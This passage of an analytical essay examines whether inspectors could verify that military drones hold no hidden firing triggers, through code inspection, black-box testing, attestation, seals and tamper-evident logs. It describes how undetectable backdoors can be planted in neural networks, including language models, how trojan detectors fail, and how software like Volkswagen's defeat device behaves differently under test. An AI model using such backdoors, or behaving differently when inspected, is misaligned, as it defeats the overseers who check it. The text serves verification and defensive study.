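Even if engineers prove the firing partition correct, most of the drone's software will have no proof. The third premise of the argument for prevention by design is that engineers can show that undeclared triggers are absent. For the unproven software, this premise depends on testing and reading the code. One objection is that no inspector could reliably rule out undeclared triggers this way, even with the complete source code and unlimited time.

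### The argument from undecidability

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use a story about a railway switch to show a limit of code inspection. An untrusted engineer delivers the switch's control software, along with its source code and a promise that it always runs quickly. The software might steer a train into a group of workers on some date or after a particular sequence of signals. A robot guard must check the code, then release the engineer if the software is sound or detain her if it is malicious. Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can make this decision correctly for every program. They apply the result to a defence ministry that wants to recheck all the software in weapons with many components from one foreign company.

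Their argument has three premises:

1. The inspector is an algorithm.
2. It must answer correctly, in a finite time, for every program that anyone could submit.
3. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some input makes the program execute a given instruction. This is true even if all the programs finish quickly.

Every automatic inspection tool will therefore sometimes flag a sound program as malicious, pass a malicious one, or never reach an answer. Englert and colleagues leave open whether a human could do better.

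The third premise rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. No algorithm can always tell whether a program eventually stops on a given input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that reads another program's code, checks whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own code, this new program would stop exactly when the algorithm's answer is that it does not, so the algorithm would be wrong.

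Englert and colleagues relate hidden triggers to the halting problem by building a controller around an arbitrary program B. The controller reads an input of length *n* and runs B for *n* steps. If B has finished by then, the controller executes a marked instruction, which on a weapon could be "launch". The controller then stops, whether or not B has finished. Some input leads to a launch exactly if B eventually stops, so an algorithm that could find every hidden launch would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

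### Why a small controller escapes the argument

The theorem is correct, but it concerns programs in general, and a real weapon controller has a fixed amount of memory. The controller in the proof needs memory that can grow without limit, because it has to run B for as many steps as its input is long.

A controller with 20 bits of memory has at most 2²⁰ states, and if it accepts 16 different inputs, it has at most about 17 million transitions. A checking program can start from "off", try every input, list each new state it reaches, and stop when there are no new states left. At a million transitions a second, this takes about 17 seconds and finds any route to a launch. With 50 bits, the same search would take about 570 years. Model checkers can often shorten the work by treating many states at once, but a mission computer with billions of bits still has too many states for an inspector to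 check them all.

The second premise also sets a higher standard than a weapons inspector needs, because an inspector can refuse to clear any program for which the checking tools give no definite answer. In the railway story, refusing would mean detaining an innocent engineer, whereas for a weapon it means sending the program back to its maker to be simplified. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers supply a machine-checkable proof with the software. They also accept that programs that an inspector cannot assess might be rare and artificial.

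### Testing a controller from the outside

If a neighbouring state is not allowed to see how the controller works, its inspectors would have to test it as a black box, sending it inputs and comparing its outputs with the declaration. Computer scientists call this conformance testing.

Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* describes a method for machines that testers can reliably reset. For each declared transition, testers reset the machine, bring it to the state where the transition starts, apply the input and check the output. They then apply further inputs to identify the state the machine has reached. For example, to check that "disarm" returns the four-state drone to surveillance, they would switch it on, arm it, disarm it and arm it again. Only a drone in surveillance responds to the last command by recording "armed".

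Suppose the drone has four declared states and accepts 16 different inputs, ten of which, such as camera commands, should never change its state. If the actual drone has no more states than declared, the whole test needs on the order of *p* × *n*³ inputs, where *p* is the number of different inputs and *n* is the number of declared states. For this drone, that is 16 × 4³ = 1,024 inputs.

Testers need a limit on the number of states because, if their longest test has 1,000 inputs, a drone could behave as declared for 1,000 inputs and differently afterwards, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) points out. They therefore have to assume that the actual machine has at most *m* states. With that assumption and a finite set of outputs, only finitely many machines are possible, so a finite set of tests can expose every wrong one, according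 to *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025). A machine that passes such a set gives the declared output on every sequence of inputs, however long. The standard procedure for generating the tests is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls a celebrated result.

The number of tests needed depends mainly on *m* − *n*, the number of extra states the machine might have. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) says the W-method needs on the order of *n*² × *p*^(*m* − *n* + 1) tests and describes the exponential factor as unavoidable. The table applies this formula to the four-state drone with 16 inputs, ignoring constant factors.

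| Extra states | 16^(*m* − *n* + 1) | Number of tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 256 | under a second |
| 2 | 4,096 | 65,536 | about a minute |
| 4 | about 1 million | about 17 million | under five hours |
| 6 | about 268 million | about 4.3 billion | about 50 days |
| 8 | about 69 billion | about 1.1 trillion | about 35 years |

Eight extra states are very few, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. One hidden bit can give the four-state drone four extra states, and two can give it twelve. Testers also seldom know where to set the limit, because an upper bound on the number of states is hard to estimate in practice (*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, 2016).

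Vaandrager and Melse partly solve this problem by proving that two standard kinds of test set also work for much larger machines, as long as every extra state can be reached in a few inputs from a state that the testers already know how to reach. This assumption is reasonable for programmers' mistakes, but not for a state that somebody wants to hide.

The classic example of a well-hidden state is a combination lock, which Edward Moore used when he founded this branch of testing in the 1950s. Suppose a drone's trigger is a sequence of 16 inputs, each chosen from 16 possibilities. There are 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ such sequences, so the trigger is a 64-bit secret. The drone needs only 15 extra states to count the correct inputs received so far. For 15 extra states, the exponential factor in the formula is also 16¹⁶. At a million sequences a second, testers would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

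Code inspection is far better than black-box testing at finding a deliberate trigger in a small program, because a reader only needs to notice that an undeclared comparison leads to a launch and doesn't have to guess the secret sequence. A reader could still miss the trigger in a program of 87,000 lines, the length of the Little Bird helicopter's original mission software.

Engineers can also make black-box testing practical by limiting the controller's memory. If the controller has only two one-bit memory cells, it can have at most four states, so there are no extra states and about 256 tests are enough. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip has no other memory or hidden circuits.

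Lee and Yannakakis also assume that the machine does not change during the test and that it has only the inputs in its specification. If the drone can also respond to the date or the air temperature, and the testers never vary them, passing the tests shows nothing about triggers that use them.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a well-documented hidden mode. Regulators tested a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed, published pattern of speeds. In these tests, the cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

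In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed tests on rollers in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit, so road driving alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

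The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

Security researchers in Bochum and San Diego later analysed hundreds of versions of the engine software, helped by leaked technical documents. They found code that compared the car's journey so far with the pattern of the official test. The software ran the exhaust cleaning fully if the two matched and reduced it otherwise. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) describes the software as working as expected only in, or very close to, laboratory conditions.

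Like the drone, the car had a hidden mode, because an undeclared trigger took it out of its declared state. The trigger was ordinary driving, so almost any journey with the right instruments would have exposed it. A hidden firing mode would be more likely to stay dormant in ordinary use. If one flight in 10,000 contains the trigger, observers who monitor 100 flights have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and they would need to monitor about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the trigger is a secret message that the owner is saving for a war, watching peacetime flights will not reveal it.

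The case is better evidence about a drone that detects inspections. Such a drone might arm only on an operator's command during inspectors' usual tests, but arm itself at other times. Measurements in normal service, like those on American roads, could reveal this.

### Software doping

The scandal led computer scientists to look for a formal definition of what Volkswagen had done. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) calls it software doping and proposes a hierarchy of definitions of "clean" programs. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists three differences between doping and a bug. With doping, the parties disagree about what the software should do. Doping can spread through a large part of the program, while a bug is typically a small coding error. And a manufacturer can find its own bugs during production, but the other party must find doping in the finished product, usually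 without seeing the code.

The definition most useful to testers is robust cleanness. The manufacturer and the other party agree on a standard input *i*, such as the speed pattern of the official test, for which the product gives an output *o*. They also agree on a way to measure distances between inputs and between outputs, and on two limits, *a* and *b*. The product is robustly clean if, for every other input *i′* with its output *o′*:

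if distance(*i*, *i′*) ≤ *a*, then distance(*o*, *o′*) ≤ *b*

Under the contract, a small departure from the official test must cause no more than a small change in behaviour. Suppose a car emits 60 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. The contract allows up to 120 milligrams more on any journey that always stays within 15 km/h of the test's speed pattern. If a tester drives 10 km/h faster throughout and measures 500 milligrams, the car has broken the contract, whatever its manufacturer intended.

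Testers can look for doping without the source code by driving patterns that are similar but not identical to the official one. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this approach for two official driving patterns used in Europe. According to *Doping Tests*, a car with an active defeat device is likely to break the contract even if the limit on the output is generous.

For the surveillance drone, the standard input could be a scripted patrol with no command to arm or fire, and the output limit would be zero launches. Inspectors would vary the route, the hour and the order of the camera commands, which should expose a drone that recognises the script. However, the contract covers only inputs near the standard ones, and a secret message can be far from all of them. Testing every message that differs from one standard 64-bit message by one to three bits takes 43,744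 tests, which cover about one in 420 trillion possible messages.

### What mathematicians have proved about neural networks

A backdoor, or trojan, is a trigger hidden in the stored numbers of a neural network, where reading the code will not reveal it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a careful customer could always find one. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that decides on loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few details of any application to get it approved.

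The paper's first result applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The paper proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that customers cannot detect by submitting inputs, because they cannot in practice find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The checkpoint on the drone relies on the same assumption, so a designer who trusts signed fire commands has to accept this result too. The result does not cover inspectors who can examine the network's stored numbers.

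A second result does cover them, but only for two simple kinds of classifier, those that use a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, even with all of the classifier's numbers and the training data. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For single-layer networks, it assumes that certain patterns hidden in random data are hard to find. Many cryptographers believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

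If its assumptions hold, the second result means that no inspection method can detect backdoors in every kind of network. It does not show that undetectable backdoors are possible in the networks that recognise vehicles, because those usually have many layers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it:

- The customer can supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This is hard to arrange when the trainer also provides the expertise.
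- The customer can train the network a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this.
- The customer can add random noise to each input, which works only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker will alter the inputs.

A newer result, from Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is more favourable to defenders. It concerns attackers who can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples. If the training procedure can teach the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule that identifies triggers. An attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In tests on four language models, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance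 when it was cryptographically hard.

This is consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers tamper with random numbers or alter the network directly. But it is of little use to a neighbouring state, because the defender needs full access to the network and examples of inputs that do and do not set off the trigger. In practice, those examples come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident. A government that trains its own network can also do more than change labels.

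### Detectors in practice

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its testers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). They ran detectors submitted by research teams on networks the teams had not seen.

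The teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's stored numbers, and became less effective as networks grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that produces the suspected behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

The testers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best scores for trigger inversion were 0.96 and 0.93 in the two rounds on object detection, a task close to what a drone's recognition software does. Its best scores were 0.71 in one cybersecurity round and 1.00 in a round on language models.

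A score of 0.96 is high, but not high enough to clear a weapon. Suppose inspectors set a detector to flag 90 per cent of trojaned networks and 10 per cent of clean ones, which is roughly what such a score permits. If ten networks in 1,000 have trojans, the detector flags nine of them and 99 clean ones. Only one in twelve flagged networks has a trojan, and one of the ten trojaned networks passes undetected.

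Inspectors would probably do worse than this in practice. In the first object-detection round, the teams could develop their detectors on 144 similar networks, knowing which ones had hidden triggers. Someone examining a single foreign drone would have no such collection. Detectors that did well in one round often did poorly in another, even when both involved image classification. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on language models got widely varying scores when testers tried them on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst score was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change lowered the scores only slightly, so unreliable triggers are not always much harder to find.

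Some clean networks had also learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. They conclude that there is always a chance that a detector will miss a trojan, and that nobody can yet be certain that one has been completely removed.

### What testers could clear on the drone

Testers could rule out hidden triggers most easily in the surveillance drone's physical interlock, by withholding each required condition in turn and measuring whether current reaches the missile. They could also rule them out in the checkpoint's final decision by trying all 32 combinations of its pass-or-fail checks, provided that the decision does not depend on earlier commands.

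Testing could not rule out a hidden trigger in the checkpoint's signature check, which accepts messages signed with the operator's key and rejects practically everything else. If the owner had secretly added a second key, the tests would give the same results, because nobody could guess a valid signature made with it. Inspectors would need to read the list of keys and the code, or check a formal proof, to establish that the checkpoint accepts only the declared key.

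For a drone that attacks by diving, the monitor on the steering is difficult to test even if it has no memory. Suppose the monitor uses the drone's position to the nearest metre in a 10-kilometre square, 1,000 possible heights and 100 speeds. Testing all 10¹³ combinations at a million a second would take about 116 days, and including the direction of flight would take longer.

Testing the mission computer and the recognition network is still worthwhile because it finds ordinary faults, but it can't rule out a deliberate trigger in either. Assurance therefore has to come from the partition and the checkpoint. In a declared autonomous mode, the checkpoint can't verify the network's label, and no existing test of the network can make up for this.

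## Whether the fielded weapon matches the one that was checked

A proof or a test covers only the copy of the weapon that engineers examined. The argument for prevention by design therefore needs a fourth premise, that the weapon in the field is the same as that copy. Altmann disputes this premise, objecting that an owner could upload an autonomous version soon after an inspection. Mittelsteadt largely agrees and says an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term.

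Any remedy therefore has to work against an owner who has sole possession of the drone between inspections, but it need not be perfect. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it exposed any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A remedy can meet that standard by making changes slow or ensuring that they leave a trace inspectors will find.

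### From source code to installed program

Inspectors read source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. To check that the two match, inspectors could compile the source themselves and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the owner's file. The hashes often differ even when everyone is honest, because many compilers insert details such as the date or a folder name. In a reproducible build, engineers remove such details and specify the version of every tool, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file.

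This method requires no secret keys, but it depends on a compiler that hasn't been tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in 1984 how a doctored compiler could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If both sides used that compiler, their files would match and both would contain the backdoor. Inspectors can reduce this risk by repeating the build with an independently obtained compiler, or by relying on a proof that extends to the machine code, as seL4's does on one family of processors.

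Inspectors also need the source code, which an owner might show them for a small firing partition but probably not for the whole drone. The recognition network's weights come from training rather than source code, and engineers who repeat the training rarely get exactly the same weights.

Inspectors can use a reproducible build to determine what the approved file should be, but not which file the drone is running a week later, so it doesn't answer Altmann's objection.

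### Secure start-up and attestation

With secure start-up, a processor first runs a short program that nobody can alter. This program checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid, and each later program does the same for the one after it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such a system on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip for data centres, whose root keys are fused into the chip at manufacture. Like any signature check, secure start-up would block a stranger's software but not the owner's, because the owner can sign it. Requiring a second signature from the inspectors would prevent the owner from loading software alone, but the owner would then need a rival's consent to fix a bug.

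Attestation lets an outsider ask a device which software it contains. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange for small processors:

1. The verifier sends the device a new random number, the challenge.
2. Protected code on the device combines the challenge with the contents of the program memory and a secret key, and computes a short code from them.
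3. The device sends back this code.
4. The verifier checks whether it matches the approved program.

In symbols, the answer is H = MAC_K(challenge ‖ memory). MAC is a kind of hash that only someone with the key K can compute, and ‖ means "followed by". The challenge stops the device from replaying an old answer, and the key stops other software from forging one.

The answer describes the memory only at the moment of the check. Suppose a neighbouring state checks a drone on 1 March and 1 April, and the owner loads an attack version on 10 March and restores the approved one on 20 March. Both answers would be correct. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon address this with a small, formally verified circuit that records when the program memory last changed. The attestation also covers this record, so the April answer would show a change on 20 March, which the owner would have to explain.

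The circuit was built for processors with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, which might be enough for a checkpoint. It should also raise few false alarms there, because the checkpoint's program should rarely change.

### Why the owner's keys matter

All of this depends on who controls the key and the chip. *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on attestation in cloud computing, assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign a false report and that the system for certifying its keys is secure. A cloud customer can reasonably accept these assumptions because the company that runs the computer usually didn't make the chip. They are harder to accept for a drone, because the state that owns it may also have commissioned the chip and installed the key.

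Suppose the defence ministry has kept a copy of K, and the neighbour sends the challenge 7291. An office computer with the key and the approved program can calculate the answer that a drone running that program would give. The neighbour learns only that somebody has the key and the program, which it already knew, and still can't tell what the drone is running.

A foreign manufacturer or a joint body could install the key instead and keep it from the owner. But the owner would still have the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules for AI training, reports that hardware security specialists generally think unlimited physical access is enough to undermine attestation and signature checks. Ansari says the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access is narrowing but still substantial. He also warns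 against assuming that security shown in data centres carries over to small devices in the field. A military drone is such a device, and its owner has physical access to it in the hangar most of the time.

### Stored hashes and a hashing device

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors hash the code at the end of an inspection and keep the hash. On their next visit, they hash the code again and compare the two hashes. A state could allow this without revealing the code. For checks between visits, he proposes fitting a drone with a "hashing device" that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer. The device is theoretical, and he admits it would be somewhat invasive.

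The weakness he discusses is that someone might find two programs with the same hash, which he rightly calls immensely improbable. A more serious problem is that if the device gets its copy of the code from the drone's own software, altered software could supply the approved version. The device would have to directly read every memory from which the drone can run a program, and sign each hash with a key that the owner cannot extract. It would then need the same protection as an attestation chip.

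A drone that broadcasts during a war helps its enemies locate it, so the owner would probably want to switch the device off just when the neighbour most wanted to check the drone. Routine updates are another problem, because each one changes the hash if the device hashes all of the drone's code. Mittelsteadt's option of hashing only the zone that inspectors have examined works better, provided that the partition keeps that zone separate from the rest of the code.

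He also considers giving inspectors a scrambled copy of the code to compare line by line later. The copy would run normally, but people could not read it. He cites DARPA's estimate that the best scrambling techniques of the time took only about a day to undo.

### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

Electronic devices emit faint radiation in patterns that depend on the code they are running. Mittelsteadt proposes a sensor that stores the patterns of the approved software and alerts inspectors when it detects an unfamiliar pattern. A drone runs many programs at once, so the signals are too garbled for anyone to identify the algorithms. He sees this as an advantage because the sensor can detect a change without exposing the design.

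Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research that used nearly the same method and detected injected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. That rate may not hold for a weapon whose owner is the suspect, because the owner can test changes against the sensor before using them. He also notes that emissions drift as chips wear, that power lines and radar jammers interfere, and that a neural network's emissions may vary with the data it processes.

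Even rare false alarms would add up. If 1,000 drones each fly ten hours a week and each sensor gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, inspectors receive ten false alarms every week, and the owner can dismiss a real alarm as another false one. The sensors also can't detect hidden code until it runs, so if it runs only at the moment of attack, the alarm may come after the missile has left the wing.

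### Fixed logic and seals

The most direct answer to Altmann is a program that nobody can replace. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that storing all code in read-only memory would trivially prevent infection, but they reject this for general use because it rules out legitimate updates. Giving up updates is a more attractive option for a checkpoint, and fuze designers already accept it for their safety logic.

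The checkpoint's list of keys is harder to make permanent. If an enemy steals an operator's key, the owner must be able to cancel it and add another, but an owner who can add keys freely can also add a secret one. One compromise would be write-once memory with, say, eight slots. A key written to a slot could not be erased, so inspectors could read the slots at each visit and ask about any new key.

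Mittelsteadt similarly suggests that inspectors check for AI by looking for the specialised chips that run it, which a software upload cannot add. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be fast enough on a small drone. He would therefore use this check only as a first step.

An owner can still remove a fixed chip and solder in another. A seal can't keep anyone out of the box that holds the chip, but it lets inspectors detect that somebody has opened it. A good seal has a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern of scratches. Inspectors photograph this feature when they fit the seal and check it against the photograph when they return. They don't need a secret key, but they have to assume that the owner can't copy the seal or get into the box another way.

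Maintenance limits how much of the drone can be sealed. If technicians open the nose every week to service the camera, a broken seal there is not evidence of tampering. A sealed box around only the checkpoint and the interlock could stay closed for months. If the program inside that box were fixed, the owner could not change the firing rules by radio in seconds. Technicians would have to work on each drone by hand and would leave a broken or forged seal. The owner could still upload new target-recognition software, so the sealed box addresses Altmann's objection only on whether the drone can fire without authorisation. His objection still largely applies to a declared autonomous mode.

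### Hidden circuits in chips

Seals protect a chip from changes after inspection, but it may already contain a hidden circuit when it leaves the factory. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues trace the first public discussion of malicious circuits to the US Department of Defense in 2005. They say such a circuit could, for example, act as a kill switch.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a malicious circuit in a fielded weapon. In the best-known claim, a 2012 paper cited in *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military chip. The manufacturer denied having designed any feature to bypass its customers' security, and some critics thought the researchers had found a leftover test function. An inspector would have to worry about either a backdoor or a test function, since any undocumented feature can be misused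 whatever its purpose.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a study that measured how well inspectors could find changes to a chip. One team had the designs of four chips and the finished chips. Since nobody could alter the chips after manufacture, a colleague made 40 small changes to the designs, and the team had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. The team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took thousands of electron microscope images, and used software to compare over 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks that perform logical operations, with the designs.

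It found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. It also raised about 500 false alarms, or one for every 3,000 cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later found all of the changes with a better method. But they also found that every chip generation in the study had some cells that look alike in such images and do different things. Designers of a checkpoint could avoid those cells.

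These studies start from an honest design and look for changes made in the factory or on the way there. A neighbouring state that distrusts the owner would have to review the design as well. The imaging also destroys the chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that thorough methods need special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, so laboratories usually apply them to small samples or to parts that already look suspicious.

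*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheaper check that leaves the chip intact and in place. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits of some chips through the back. However, the light's wavelength of around 1,000 nanometres is far too long to show the separate parts of a 28-nanometre cell.

### Processors from the 1970s

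Nuclear disarmament researchers have faced the same problem. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements and displays only "pass" or "fail". The country that owns the warhead must trust the device not to leak the measurements, and the inspectors must trust that it has no hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no device had met both conditions after about thirty years of research.

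They built their inspection device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple IIe home computer. They trust it because a processor this weak leaves little room for a hidden program, and because nobody in the 1970s could plausibly have sabotaged it to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist. It has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. The device's program takes up about 4,000 bytes. In tests, the device clearly distinguished a reference object from a slightly different one, using 150 measurements of each. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

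A 6502 could easily compare the times and positions in an authorisation, but it would be slow to check signatures. A 2,048-bit signature fills 256 bytes, so multiplying two numbers of that size takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 small multiplications. The 6502 has no multiply instruction and needs roughly 100 steps for each small multiplication, or about six and a half seconds for all of them at a million steps a second. Checking a signature takes at least two of these large multiplications plus divisions, so it could take half a minute, which may be acceptable for a parked truck but not for much else.

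The argument from age also needs evidence that the chip is old. Factories still make the 6502, so an owner could pass off a new, altered one as old. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm their age, but had done neither. The idea remains a proposal, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) now describes a method that avoids the problem by removing digital hardware from the measurement. A weapon controller needs some logic, but the case for using as few transistors as possible still applies.

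### Hardware checks for AI agreements

Most recent work on how rival states could verify each other's hardware concerns data centres, where governments might one day want to check how others train AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably, partly because a verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers.

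*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states, with a fully open design that anyone could audit. Ansari describes one version as a small processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets or permanently disables itself if someone breaks in. He says it needs research, and reports an estimate that metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

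A drone could carry a similar device on the wire to the missile. Both states would vet the device's design, and any software the owner uploaded elsewhere would not matter. But inspectors can return to equipment in a data centre, while this device would leave with the drone. Commanders whose drones come under fire would also worry about a device that disables itself when damaged. Ansari argues that hardware for such agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic.

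### How many weapons to open

If tampering leaves physical traces, inspectors don't have to open every weapon. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that most attacks on an AI chip's security features cause damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, so inspectors can detect tampering if a random sample includes just one altered chip.

Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has altered 10. The chance that the first drone inspectors open is unaltered is 990/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 989/999, and so on. Multiplying the first 258 of these fractions gives just under 0.05, so inspectors who open 258 drones at random have a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one altered drone. Their chance of finding the alteration is the same only if opening an altered drone always reveals it. The table also gives the approximate numbers of drones they would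 need to open if they noticed the change only half the time.

| Altered drones among 1,000 | Drones to open if the change always shows | Drones to open if it shows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | impossible |
| 10 | 258 | about 520 |
| 50 | 57 | about 115 |
| 100 | 29 | about 60 |

If 10 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have been altered, and opening an altered drone reveals the change half the time, opening 258 drones gives only about a 75 per cent chance of detection. If only one drone has been altered, opening all 1,000 gives a 50 per cent chance. If opening a drone never reveals the change, for example because the owner restored the approved software the night before, inspectors will not detect it however many drones they open.

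How often inspectors detect a change depends on what the owner altered. An extra firing wire is hard to miss. Inspectors can detect altered software only if they can read the memory directly and the owner has had no chance to restore the original software, so a record of the last change would help. An altered circuit may be visible only under an electron microscope. Inspecting 258 chips this way destroys them, which is affordable only if the checkpoint sits on a cheap board that technicians can replace without scrapping the drone.

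The inspectors must also pick the drones themselves and keep each one in sight until they open it, or the owner could substitute unaltered ones. The calculation covers only the 1,000 drones on the owner's list. If the ten altered drones are in an undeclared hangar, inspectors can open all 1,000 and find none of them.

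## Engagement records that cannot be altered or left out

The fifth premise of the argument for prevention by design is that every engagement leaves a record, so inspectors who never find the ten altered drones could still learn what those drones did. To be useful, the log must have integrity and be complete, and engineers know far more about securing one of these properties than the other. A log has integrity if nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed, as a technician might try to do after an engagement. It is complete if every engagement has an entry, so an unlogged firing channel makes it incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from financial auditing, where checking that the recorded events happened is separate from checking that the books contain every event.

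### A chain of three entries

Engineers protect integrity with a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on records for AI software, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

In a toy version, "armed" is numbered 11, "disarmed" 12, "fired" 13 and "launch complete" 14. The chain starts from 0. To get each new link, the drone multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the new entry's number and keeps the last two digits.

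| Entry | Original log | Link | Altered log | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | armed | 11 | armed | 11 |
| 2 | fired | 90 | disarmed | 89 |
| 3 | launch complete | 44 | launch complete | 37 |

The link for "fired" is 7 × 11 + 13 = 90. If someone later changes the word to "disarmed", the calculation gives 89, which doesn't match the stored 90. A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate this link and the later ones so that the log is consistent again, but it then ends in 37, and anyone who noted the original 44 will see that the log has changed.

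The forger could instead delete the last two entries. Removing entries from the end of a chain always leaves a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains for a biosecurity program's log, so an outsider needs to hold both the latest link and the number of entries.

### Keys that change after every entry

A drone out of radio contact cannot send its latest link to anyone. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a log for machines that an attacker might capture before they can report. On a drone it would work like this:

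1. Before take-off, the drone and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a random starting key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the drone extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code over the new link.
3. The drone replaces the key with its hash, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and destroys the old key.

The trusted computer stores A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every code. An intruder who takes over the drone after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Because nobody can reverse the hash, the intruder cannot forge the earlier entries. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the gap at the next contact. It will also detect the loss of the whole log, since it has a record that the drone started one.

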